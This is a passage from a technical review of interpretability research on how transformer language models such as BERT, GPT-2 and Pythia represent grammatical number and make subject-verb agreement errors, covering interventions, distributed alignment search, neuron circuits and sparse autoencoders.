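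Hao and Linzen conclude that a second clue makes BERT spread the number over more positions. Lasri and colleagues found separate encodings, which suggests another possible reason. Directions found on nouns may not have changed the number at "admires", in which case BERT could still read the right number there.

The choice of directions matters a lot in the top layers. In layers 10 to 12, directions found at the subject had no effect, even when Hao and Linzen applied them everywhere, but directions found at the main verb's position cut accuracy to 7.6% in layer 12.

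The edit was also selective. Applying it to words other than nouns and verbs did not impair BERT's predictions of those words. In contrast, an edit along eight random directions multiplied perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 52.8 on average. The main results were similar in 25 other BERT models trained from different random starting weights.

Hao and Linzen argue that the linear encoding fully determines BERT's choice of verb, whereas earlier interventions had only modest effects. But an $\alpha$ of 5 makes the reversed number four times as strong as the original, and the intervention's effect grew with $\alpha$. An exaggerated plural might override information that a plural of normal strength would not.

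Reversing the number of every word also reverses the attractor's number. In "The author that the teachers admire", the edit makes "author" plural and "teachers" singular, so the result cannot show how the two nouns compete. The paper also does not analyse the 8.3% of sentences that BERT got wrong before the edit.

### Right number, wrong clause

A model can represent every noun's number correctly and still make an agreement error if it takes the wrong noun as the subject. In "The skater that the officers love is happy", "is" comes after the relative clause and agrees with "skater". If BERT represents the missing verb as inside the relative clause, it should choose "are" to agree with "officers".

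Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, tested this by editing information about the clause instead of number. They trained probes to tell words inside a relative clause from words outside one, using 4,800 sentences for each of five clause types. Control sentences such as "My cousin liked the book and hated movies" contained the same words without a relative clause. All verbs were in the past tense, so the probes were unlikely to pick up verb agreement.

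The researchers then edited the state at the masked verb along eight directions. For each direction $w_j$, scaled to length 1, the new value was

$$\lambda_j' = \pm\,4\,\lvert h \cdot w_j \rvert,$$

with a plus for "inside the clause" and a minus for "outside". They measured the probability of error, which is the wrong form's share of the combined probability of "is" and "are". In sentences with an attractor, it averaged 8% before the edit.

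Pushing the masked verb "inside" raised the probability of error by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest effect in layer 7. Pushing it "outside" lowered that probability by at most 2 points, in layer 6. Neither edit had a significant effect when the two nouns had the same number or when there was no relative clause, which is consistent with the edits changing which noun the verb agrees with but not the nouns' number. Probes distinguished inside from outside with over 90% accuracy in all 12 layers, but the edits changed the verb as expected only in layers 5 to 8.

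Ravfogel and colleagues also looked separately at the sentences that BERT got wrong. Pushing the masked verb "outside" in these sentences lowered the probability of error by up to 16 points and corrected up to 30% of the verbs. This direct evidence about errors suggests that some of them begin when the model misreads the sentence's structure. In the table of failures at the start of this report, such an error would look like an outweighed number, because the attractor's number prevails at the verb, but the fault would be in how the model identified the subject.

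The repairs do not prove that BERT had misread the clause. If the hidden state already encoded the verb as outside the clause, the edit would make that signal four times as strong, which might be enough to overcome an attractor. The paper does not report whether the probes classified the verb as inside the clause more often in the errors than in other sentences. Some repairs could also be accidental, because accuracy on a set of only errors can only rise. Editing the same sentences along random directions would show how many verbs change by chance, but the paper does not report this.

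### One agreement axis in six models

Newer work extends reversal to larger models that read from left to right. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (February 2026), Schiffman examined six of them, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (32 billion). He looked for directions in the last word's state that vary between prompts and also affect the model's preference for "are" and "were" over "is" and "was". In each model, a single direction stood out. It was close to the difference between the average plural and average singular states (cosine similarity 0.92).

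There were 1,200 prompts, half for finding the direction and half for testing it. In all of them, the attractor had the opposite number to the subject, as in "The key to the cabinets". The scores are areas under the curve, based on how strongly the model prefers plural verbs after each prompt:

| Model | Layer | Unchanged | Only the axis kept | Axis removed | Axis reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
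| GPT-2 Small | 11 of 12 | 0.911 | 0.994 | 0.241 | 0.038 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 22 of 24 | 0.934 | 0.997 | 0.217 | 0.023 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.921 | 0.975 | 0.244 | 0.021 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 28 of 32 | 0.808 | 0.918 | 0.209 | 0.092 |
| Gemma-2 | 42 of 42 | 0.886 | 0.978 | 0.102 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5 | 62 of 64 | 0.890 | 0.949 | 0.213 | 0.076 |

Removing the axis lowered scores well below the roughly 0.5 expected from chance, so the rest of the state favoured the wrong verb. The likely reason is the attractor, which always had the opposite number from the subject. Keeping only the axis improved every score, as it would if the attractor influenced the verb mainly through other directions. Schiffman does not make this argument. A second set of prompts, in which the two nouns vary independently in number, could test it, but the paper uses that set to compare ways of finding the axis.

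One of his examples allows a rough estimate of how much the axis contributes. After "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the axis lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. The log odds of "are" against "is" went from −2.14 to about +4.32. If the contributions simply add up, the axis contributes half the difference, about 3.2 in either direction. Everything else, including "cabinets", contributes the midpoint, about +1.1, which favours "are". The unedited model chose correctly because the axis contributed more than this towards "is". If the axis had contributed less than 1.1, the model would have made an error.

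The scores do not measure how often a model chose the wrong verb, because they only compare prompts with each other. A model that preferred "is" after every prompt could still score 1.0 if the preference was always weaker for plural subjects. The axis also lies near the end of each network, at the last word, so it shows where number affects the choice of verb but not where the model first stored it.

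Schiffman calls the axis shared because the same prompts fall at similar points along it in different models. The correlations between their positions were 0.92 to 0.97 among the GPT-2 models and 0.62 to 0.94 between model families. They stayed positive after he accounted for the number of both nouns, so the strength of each prompt's singular or plural signal was also somewhat similar across models. The same phrases might therefore be prone to errors in several models, although he did not test this.

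He also reversed number while the models wrote text. Before each new word, the procedure checks whether "is", "are", "was" and "were" have enough combined probability for agreement to matter. If so, it makes a small test edit to measure how much the preference for singular or plural verbs changes, then calculates the edit needed to reverse that preference. In a made-up example, the log odds favour plural verbs by 2.0, and a test edit of strength 0.1 lowers this to 1.6, a change of −4 per unit of strength. Reaching −0.5, which favours singular verbs, then takes a strength of 2.5/4 = 0.625.

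GPT-2 Medium went on to write "all men is created equal", and LLaMA-3.1 wrote "artificial intelligence have already made great strides". Errors on the four verbs are expected, because the procedure chooses a strength that will reverse them. The error with "have" is more informative, since that verb was not used to find the axis. Because the experimenter caused these errors, they show that a change along the axis is enough to produce an agreement error, but not that ordinary errors arise this way.

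### Learning which direction to swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds a direction by its effect on the model's output, so it needs no probe. Like activation patching, it uses a base sentence and a source sentence, but it swaps only the part of the state that lies along a direction $a$ of length 1:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big[(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}) \cdot a\big]\,a$$

Training adjusts $a$ to maximize the probability of the verb that fits the source sentence. Suppose $a$ is the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, "key" is (1.0, −1.5) and "keys" is (2.0, 1.0). Their values along $a$ are −0.6 and 2.0. The swap adds 2.6 times $a$ to "key", giving (2.56, 0.58), which has the plural value of 2.0 along $a$ and otherwise matches the original "key".

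DAS may find a direction that affects the verb in a way the model does not normally use. In another invented case, the first coordinate of a state is +1 after plural subjects and −1 after singular ones, but no later component reads it. Later layers would raise the log odds of "are" by 4 if the second coordinate were 1, but it is always 0, so the model uses neither coordinate for agreement.

Now let $a$ be (0.71, 0.71). The plural state minus the singular one is (2, 0), and its component along $a$ is (1, 1). Swapping in the plural state's component along $a$ turns the singular state (−1, 0) into (0, 1) and raises the log odds of "are" by 4. No other direction has a larger effect here, so training would converge to $a$. A probe would not have this problem, because a coordinate that is always 0 carries no information about number.

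Copying the whole plural state, (1, 0), would have left the verb unchanged. Comparing the two patches is therefore a useful check, and a single direction that has more effect than the full state is suspect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda call this kind of problem an "interpretability illusion" in a 2024 paper, which Schiffman cites as a reason to test directions by ablation. Wu and colleagues, several of whom had helped develop DAS, published a reply the same year.

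DAS can also overfit, learning a direction that works only for sentences like those in its training set. Kumon and Yanaka (2026) found this in Pythia-1B in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, where they applied DAS to filler–gap dependencies and negative polarity items rather than agreement. In a filler–gap dependency, a word such as "who" stands for a missing object ("The man knows who the teacher liked"). Negative polarity items are words such as "any" that need a suitable context ("No student liked any").

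The training set had 200 examples of each construction. One test set used the same vocabulary and sentence templates, and another used entirely different words and a new template. DAS failed to generalise to the second set, but ordinary activation patching, which requires no training, gave consistent results on both. Changing the learning rate or the number of training steps made little difference.

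DAS also found weaker effects than patching did in the output of the attention layers, even on familiar vocabulary, especially in the early and middle layers. This made the later layers look relatively more important than they were. The two methods agreed more closely on individual attention heads.

Overfitting is a plausible risk for grammatical number too. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that Pythia-70M has separate plural features for words about people and words about objects, so a direction trained on "author" and "teacher" might not work for "key" and "cabinet". Before accepting that a single direction carries number, as in the claim about Pythia-1B in the next section, one should test that direction on nouns and verbs that were not used to train it.

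## The neurons and attention heads behind agreement in transformers

Patching and erasing hidden states can narrow down the words and layers at which a transformer depends on the subject's number. Circuit studies look for the individual parts that store the number, move it and turn it into a verb form. Nearly all of these studies examine sentences the model gets right. In the main exception, Solinsky and Pakhomov traced attraction in a small transformer to one plural feature at a known word and layer.

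### Earlier circuits

Yao and colleagues briefly review the history of this work. In 2024, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found an attention head in Gemma-2B that carries number to the verb in both English and Spanish. In 2025, Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to build agreement circuits for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B with fewer than 250 parts each.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for four tasks, including agreement, through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest set of connections between heads and MLPs that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. Larger models tended to have larger agreement circuits (correlation of 0.72). Most models kept their ability once they had learned the task, but Pythia-70M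 got worse at agreement towards the end of training.

The paper concludes that a model keeps the same algorithm even when different heads take over parts of it, but it tested this only on a task in which the model chooses between two names. For agreement, it reports performance, circuit size and how much the circuit's parts overlap between checkpoints, so it remains unclear whether the algorithm stays the same.

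### Necessity and sufficiency

Yao and colleagues worked at the finer scale of single neurons. A neuron here is one unit inside an MLP. It computes a number from the state at its position, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream. Pythia-1B, their main model, has 8,192 neurons in each of its 16 layers. The test sentences follow the pattern "The guard near the doctors" and use 16 nouns for people and six prepositions. The verbs are "is", "was", "has" and their plurals.

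Two scores measure how much a set of components contributes. Necessity uses $g$, the average log odds of the base sentence's correct verb form against the other form:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{g_{\text{base}} - g_{\text{averaged}}}{g_{\text{base}}}$$

Here the experimenter replaces each component's activation with its average over many sentences. Sufficiency is the share $R$ from activation patching, using activations from the same sentence with the subject's number switched.

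Pythia-1B has an average margin of 3.48. Averaging the activations of the final circuit lowers it to 0.76, so the necessity is (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48 = 78%. Swapping them for those from the source sentences, which have an average margin of −3.48, lowers it to −2.29, so the sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29)/(3.48 + 3.48) = 83%. The remaining margin of 0.76 after averaging still favours the correct form on average, so a necessity of 78% does not mean that the model gets 78% of the verbs wrong without the circuit.

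### Eighteen neurons and one head

The circuit consists of 18 neurons and one attention head, which the paper calls L13 H7 (layer 13, head 7, both counted from 0). It covers the three steps from subject to verb:

1. At the subject, ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 respond to plural nouns. On 447 pairs of nouns, their average activations were between 1.0 and 3.6 for plurals and about −0.1 for singulars. Verbs, adjectives and other non-nouns left them near zero too.
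2. At the last word before the verb, L13 H7 brings in the number. It takes most of it directly from the subject. What it takes from the preposition has about half as much effect, which suggests an indirect route like the one through "que" in French.
3. Also at the last word, eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 respond to the number that has arrived and change the scores of the verb forms. One has an average activation of 2.88 after plural subjects and −0.06 after singular ones, and it promotes "are", "were" and "have". Another has the opposite pattern and promotes the singular forms.

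Yao and colleagues found these neurons by ranking all the candidates with a gradient method similar to attribution patching and adding a few by hand. They then removed three of the resulting 21 because the circuit worked about as well without them. They acknowledge that their selection involved several judgment calls and that a smaller or stronger circuit may exist.

They compared the circuit with a much larger set, containing the same head and all of the roughly 115,000 neurons in the layers and positions under study. The table also shows the head alone and two parts of its output:

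| Components | Margin after averaging | Necessity | Margin after swapping | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head and 18 neurons | 0.76 | 78% | −2.29 | 83% |
| Head and all neurons in scope | 0.58 | 83% | −2.64 | 88% |
| Head alone | 1.15 | 67% | −1.25 | 68% |
| One direction of the head's output | 1.01 | 71% | −1.50 | 71% |
| Other 255 dimensions of the output | 3.64 | −5% | 3.71 | −3% |

The comparison leaves out the MLP in layer 0 because averaging its output at the subject severely damaged the predictions. Yao and colleagues suggest that this MLP may construct the subject's number, which the circuit then carries. If so, an error caused by a badly stored number could originate before the first neuron in the circuit.

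The circuit also describes only how the subject's number travels through the model. Each minimal pair keeps the second noun the same, so the swaps don't show how "doctors" influences the verb.

### A single direction in the head

The 71% in the table comes from a direction that Yao and colleagues found with distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS can find directions that the model does not normally use, but averaging such a direction should have little effect. Averaging this one removes most of the preference for the correct verb. The direction has slightly more effect than the whole head (68%), which could be a warning sign, but the other 255 dimensions account for the difference with an effect of −3%.

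The single direction may be overfit to the nouns and prepositions used to find it, because its scores come from new combinations of those same words. Yao and colleagues tested the whole circuit on new words but report no such test for the direction.

### Neurons that oppose agreement

Five of the eight neurons at the last word reduce the correct verb's margin over the incorrect one. Four of them become active after plural subjects, and one after singular subjects. Replacing any one of the five with its average activation raised the margin by 2.7% to 7.0%, and replacing all five raised it by 24.7%, or about 0.86 in log odds.

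These neurons respond to the number that reaches the last word, whether or not it is the subject's. If a plural signal wrongly arrives after a singular subject, the four neurons that oppose plural verbs should reduce the error. By themselves, these neurons would weaken whichever preference the model has without reversing it. They could still contribute to errors by leaving a smaller margin for an attractor or a general verb preference to overcome. Yao and colleagues report the neurons' effect on the average margin but do not say whether removing them corrects any verbs.

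### Where the circuit stops working

The circuit also works on sentences and words that played no part in its discovery:

| Test | Example | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | The guard near the doctors | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | The guard | 78% |
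| 80 sentences from Wikipedia | The origins of Imagism | 82% |
| 13 new subject nouns | The lawyer near the doctors | 82% |
| 36 new verb pairs | runs / run | 85% |
| Adverb before the verb | The guard near the doctors often | 42% |

The circuit clearly fails only when an adverb such as "often" follows the second noun. In these sentences, swapping the circuit's activations lowers the margin from 3.70 to 0.56, so the model still prefers the original verb on average. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the last word may work only after a noun phrase. Their results on relative clauses count against this, because the circuit still reaches 80% there even though "The guard that the doctor liked" ends in a verb. Adverbs may instead involve other heads or neurons.

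This gap is unfortunate for research on errors, because an adverb lets researchers patch the attractor and the prediction position separately. The relative-clause tests do not help much either, because their second noun is always singular. Plural attractors appear only in the prepositional sentences and the Wikipedia sentences.

### A smaller circuit, a different head and more errors

Yao and colleagues also followed the circuit through training, in Pythia-1B and in ten training runs of Pythia-410M. At each checkpoint they estimated how many neurons at the subject they needed for both necessity and sufficiency to reach 50%. They scored each head by the lower of its necessity and sufficiency. In Pythia-1B, the results were:

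| Training step | Subject neurons needed | Head L15 H7 | Head L13 H7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | under 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 67.1% |

The number of important neurons fell mostly after the model had learned agreement. In eight of the Pythia-410M runs, it dropped from between 345 and 766 at step 2,000 to between 6 and 58 at the end. In the other two runs, it rose again at about the same points as sudden jumps in training loss. The leading head changed in six of the ten runs, while many of the neurons that worked with it stayed important. A claim about where a model carries grammatical number therefore applies to one checkpoint of one training run.

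Over the same period, Pythia-1B's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 94.8%, with failures rising from two of the 192 minimal pairs to ten. Median accuracy in the Pythia-410M runs also fell, from 96.9% to 91.7%. Yet Pythia-1B's average margin rose from 3.21 to 3.48, so the average margin alone would not have shown the drop in accuracy.

The errors at the end of training all involve a second noun whose number is opposite to the subject's. Yao and colleagues mention attraction as a possible explanation, but they call the decline somewhat mysterious and do not trace the errors. A natural start would be to compare the output of L13 H7 in the failed sentences with its output in similar sentences that the model gets right. A weak signal from the head would suggest that the subject's number was stored badly or lost on the way, while a signal of normal strength would suggest that something at the last word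 outweighed it.

The change of head may also matter. Solinsky and Pakhomov explain that the attention heads and the MLP in each layer of a Pythia model work in parallel, so no neuron can respond to the output of L15 H7, which is in the last layer. L13 H7 is two layers earlier, so neurons in later layers can strengthen or oppose the grammatical number it delivers. This could make some sentences more vulnerable to error, but no one has tested it.

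### Sparse autoencoders

Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for number in features rather than neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. To choose the features that will represent a vector $h$, it calculates their strengths:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e h + b_e)$$

In this study, TopK keeps only the 32 largest of several thousand strengths. Training adjusts the weights so that the sum of the remaining features and the constant $b$ comes as close as possible to $h$. For example, if the autoencoder kept only two features and the vector for "dogs" had strengths of 1.5 for plural, 0.9 for animals and 0.2 for household objects, it would drop the household objects feature.

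Because the autoencoder can use only a few features at a time, training favors features that capture a lot about a word. But accurate reconstruction does not make a feature meaningful. The autoencoders captured about as much of the variation in an untrained copy of Pythia-70M as in the trained model. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore relied on patching to show which features influence the verb. They also suspect that their autoencoders sometimes split one feature into near-duplicates, which would make the circuits look more complicated than they are.

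### Singular as the absence of plural

Feature strengths are normally zero or positive, so a model that marked singular and plural equally should have features for both, but Solinsky and Pakhomov found almost only plural ones. In Pythia-70M, singular features on nouns appeared only in the longest relative clauses. The starting vectors of Gemma-2-2B had no singular features that mattered, and those of Llama-3.1-8B had one. Swapping that feature moved the verb preference about 32% of the way to the other grammatical number, compared with around 90% for the main plural feature in the same sentences.

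Removing plural features from a plural subject makes the models favour singular verbs. In Pythia-70M, a plural subject works mainly by suppressing a feature that promotes singular verbs and is active by default. Other features promote plural verbs directly but have less influence. The model therefore needs little support from a singular noun to favour a singular verb, much like the LSTMs with a singular default.

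The autoencoder itself could produce part of this pattern. If its constant $b$ resembled a typical singular noun, it would need extra features only for plurals, even if the model coded singular and plural equally. Yao and colleagues found their neurons without an autoencoder, so those neurons provide independent evidence. At the subject, they too respond to plurals and treat singular nouns like words that are not nouns. But at the last word, three of the eight respond to singular subjects, so the absence of a plural signal becomes an active singular signal before the model chooses the verb.

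### Which errors this predicts

If singular is partly the absence of plural, the two possible agreement errors should tend to have different causes. "The keys to the cabinet is" can occur when the plural signal from "keys" is weak or lost, because the model then defaults to a singular verb. The singular attractor, "cabinet", contributes less to this error than a plural attractor would to the opposite one. "The key to the cabinets are" needs a plural signal, and the attractor, "cabinets", is the obvious source. Losing number information from the singular subject matters less here because the default is already singular.

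It is tempting to conclude that plural attractors must also cause more attraction than singular ones, but this requires another assumption. In the invented log odds of "are" against "is" below, the default is −2, a plural subject adds 4 and a plural attractor adds 1. In the last column, a second plural has no further effect:

| Fragment | Plurals add up | Second plural adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
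| The key to the cabinet | −2 | −2 |
| The key to the cabinets | −1 | −1 |
| The keys to the cabinet | +2 | +2 |
| The keys to the cabinets | +3 | +2 |

When the contributions of plural nouns are added together, a mismatching noun reduces the margin by 1 after either subject. The singular "cabinet" adds nothing, so "keys" has less support than it would with "cabinets". The asymmetry appears only in the last column, where the margin falls by 1 after "key" and doesn't change after "keys".

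Real transformers behave more like the last column. In both of von der Malsburg and Padó's constructions, plural attractors reduced the average margin much more than singular ones did. The nested sentences on which GPT-2 fell below chance also had a singular subject between two plural nouns. These results are consistent with a marked plural, but the models could also have learned the asymmetry from errors in human writing.

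The evidence that plural subjects are more vulnerable to loss is weaker. Yao and colleagues' models preferred singular verbs early in training, which fits this prediction, but word frequency could also explain the preference. At the end of training, Pythia-1B's average margin was slightly smaller for plural subjects (3.35) than for singular ones (3.61), while GPT-2 Medium's was smaller for singular subjects. General preferences for particular verb forms could explain either result.

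A direct test would set the ten subject neurons in Pythia-1B to the values they have after singular nouns. Most of the support for "are" after plural subjects should then disappear, while predictions after singular subjects should hardly change. Yao and colleagues instead set each neuron to its average over both kinds of subject, which lies between its active and inactive values and therefore disturbs singular sentences as well.

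### A feature that causes attraction

Pythia-70M provides a more direct test of how a plural noun interferes with agreement. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should be singular to agree with "minister". According to Solinsky and Pakhomov, the plural "lawyers" interferes with this choice more than a singular "lawyer" interferes with the choice of a plural verb.

Researchers traced the interference to a feature in the fifth of six layers that promotes plural verbs across intervening words. This feature normally helps carry the main subject's number forward to a later verb. The number reaches that feature partly through the word after the subject, where one feature favours the plural and another suppresses it. A plural subject weakens the suppressing feature, letting the plural signal pass.

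However, attention copies this signal to every word of the relative clause, including words whose own verb should be singular. At "minister", it interferes with the singular signal needed for the next verb. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the feature from that word, the preference for singular verbs rose and much of the interference disappeared.

This is unusually specific evidence about attraction in a transformer, because it locates the failure at the word just before the verb, in the fifth layer, and shows what kind of failure it is. The number of "minister" is still available at that word, and the repair only removes the other noun's contribution, so the subject's number was outweighed.

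This evidence is limited because removing any feature that promotes plural verbs would favour the singular, whatever caused the interference. The case is stronger because "lawyers" activates this feature, but a comparison with other plural features of similar strength would strengthen it further. The result is also an average shift in preference, which doesn't show how many errors were corrected. Pythia-70M is the model whose agreement declined late in training, so larger models may handle such sentences differently.

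### What naming a head establishes

The claim that L13 H7 transports number is stronger than the claim that agreement suffers without it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four kinds of evidence for such claims: removing the head damages the behaviour, a probe can read the relevant information from the head's output, restoring the original output after removal repairs the damage, and moving that output into a different prompt transfers the information the head is proposed to carry.

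Quirke tested three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times, but not on agreement. In one case, removing five attention heads together from Qwen2.5-7B damaged its calculations with clock times. The leading head's output contained readable information about the task, and restoring that output repaired 82% of the damage from removing that head.

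The head therefore seemed to signal whether to add or subtract, but its effect was not specific to addition. Moving its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.209, while a control from another prompt with the same operation raised it by 1.338. The output carried something about the prompt in general. None of the heads tested this way transferred an operation cleanly.

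Quirke does not conclude that no such heads exist. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, and the method had limited success finding known signals. In a small model trained for the purpose, it succeeded in one of three training runs, and the other two were inconclusive.

Yao and colleagues' circuit transfers better. They moved its activations from one kind of sentence to another whose subject differed in number. Activations from relative clauses changed the verb in prepositional sentences with 95% to 97% sufficiency, while those from sentences with nothing between subject and verb reached only 59%. Number may also be easier to transfer than an operation, since it has just two values and the model uses it in much the same way in every sentence.

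The transfers moved the head and all 18 neurons together, so they provide less evidence about the head alone. The paper also reports no control in which the circuit's activations come from a different sentence with the same subject number, which should leave the verb unchanged. Such a control matters because in Quirke's clock-time example, the equivalent control moved the answer as much as the real test did.

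A head's name also doesn't explain how the head finds the subject. This matters because a head that copies number perfectly will still cause an agreement error if it attends to the wrong noun. Solinsky and Pakhomov examined a head in Pythia-70M that carries number from the subject to the last word. They removed autoencoder features one at a time from the query vector, which helps determine where the head attends. Removal cut the transfer of number by more than half for about 11.0% of the features and 11.6% of random directions, so the autoencoder revealed nothing about how the head selects the subject.
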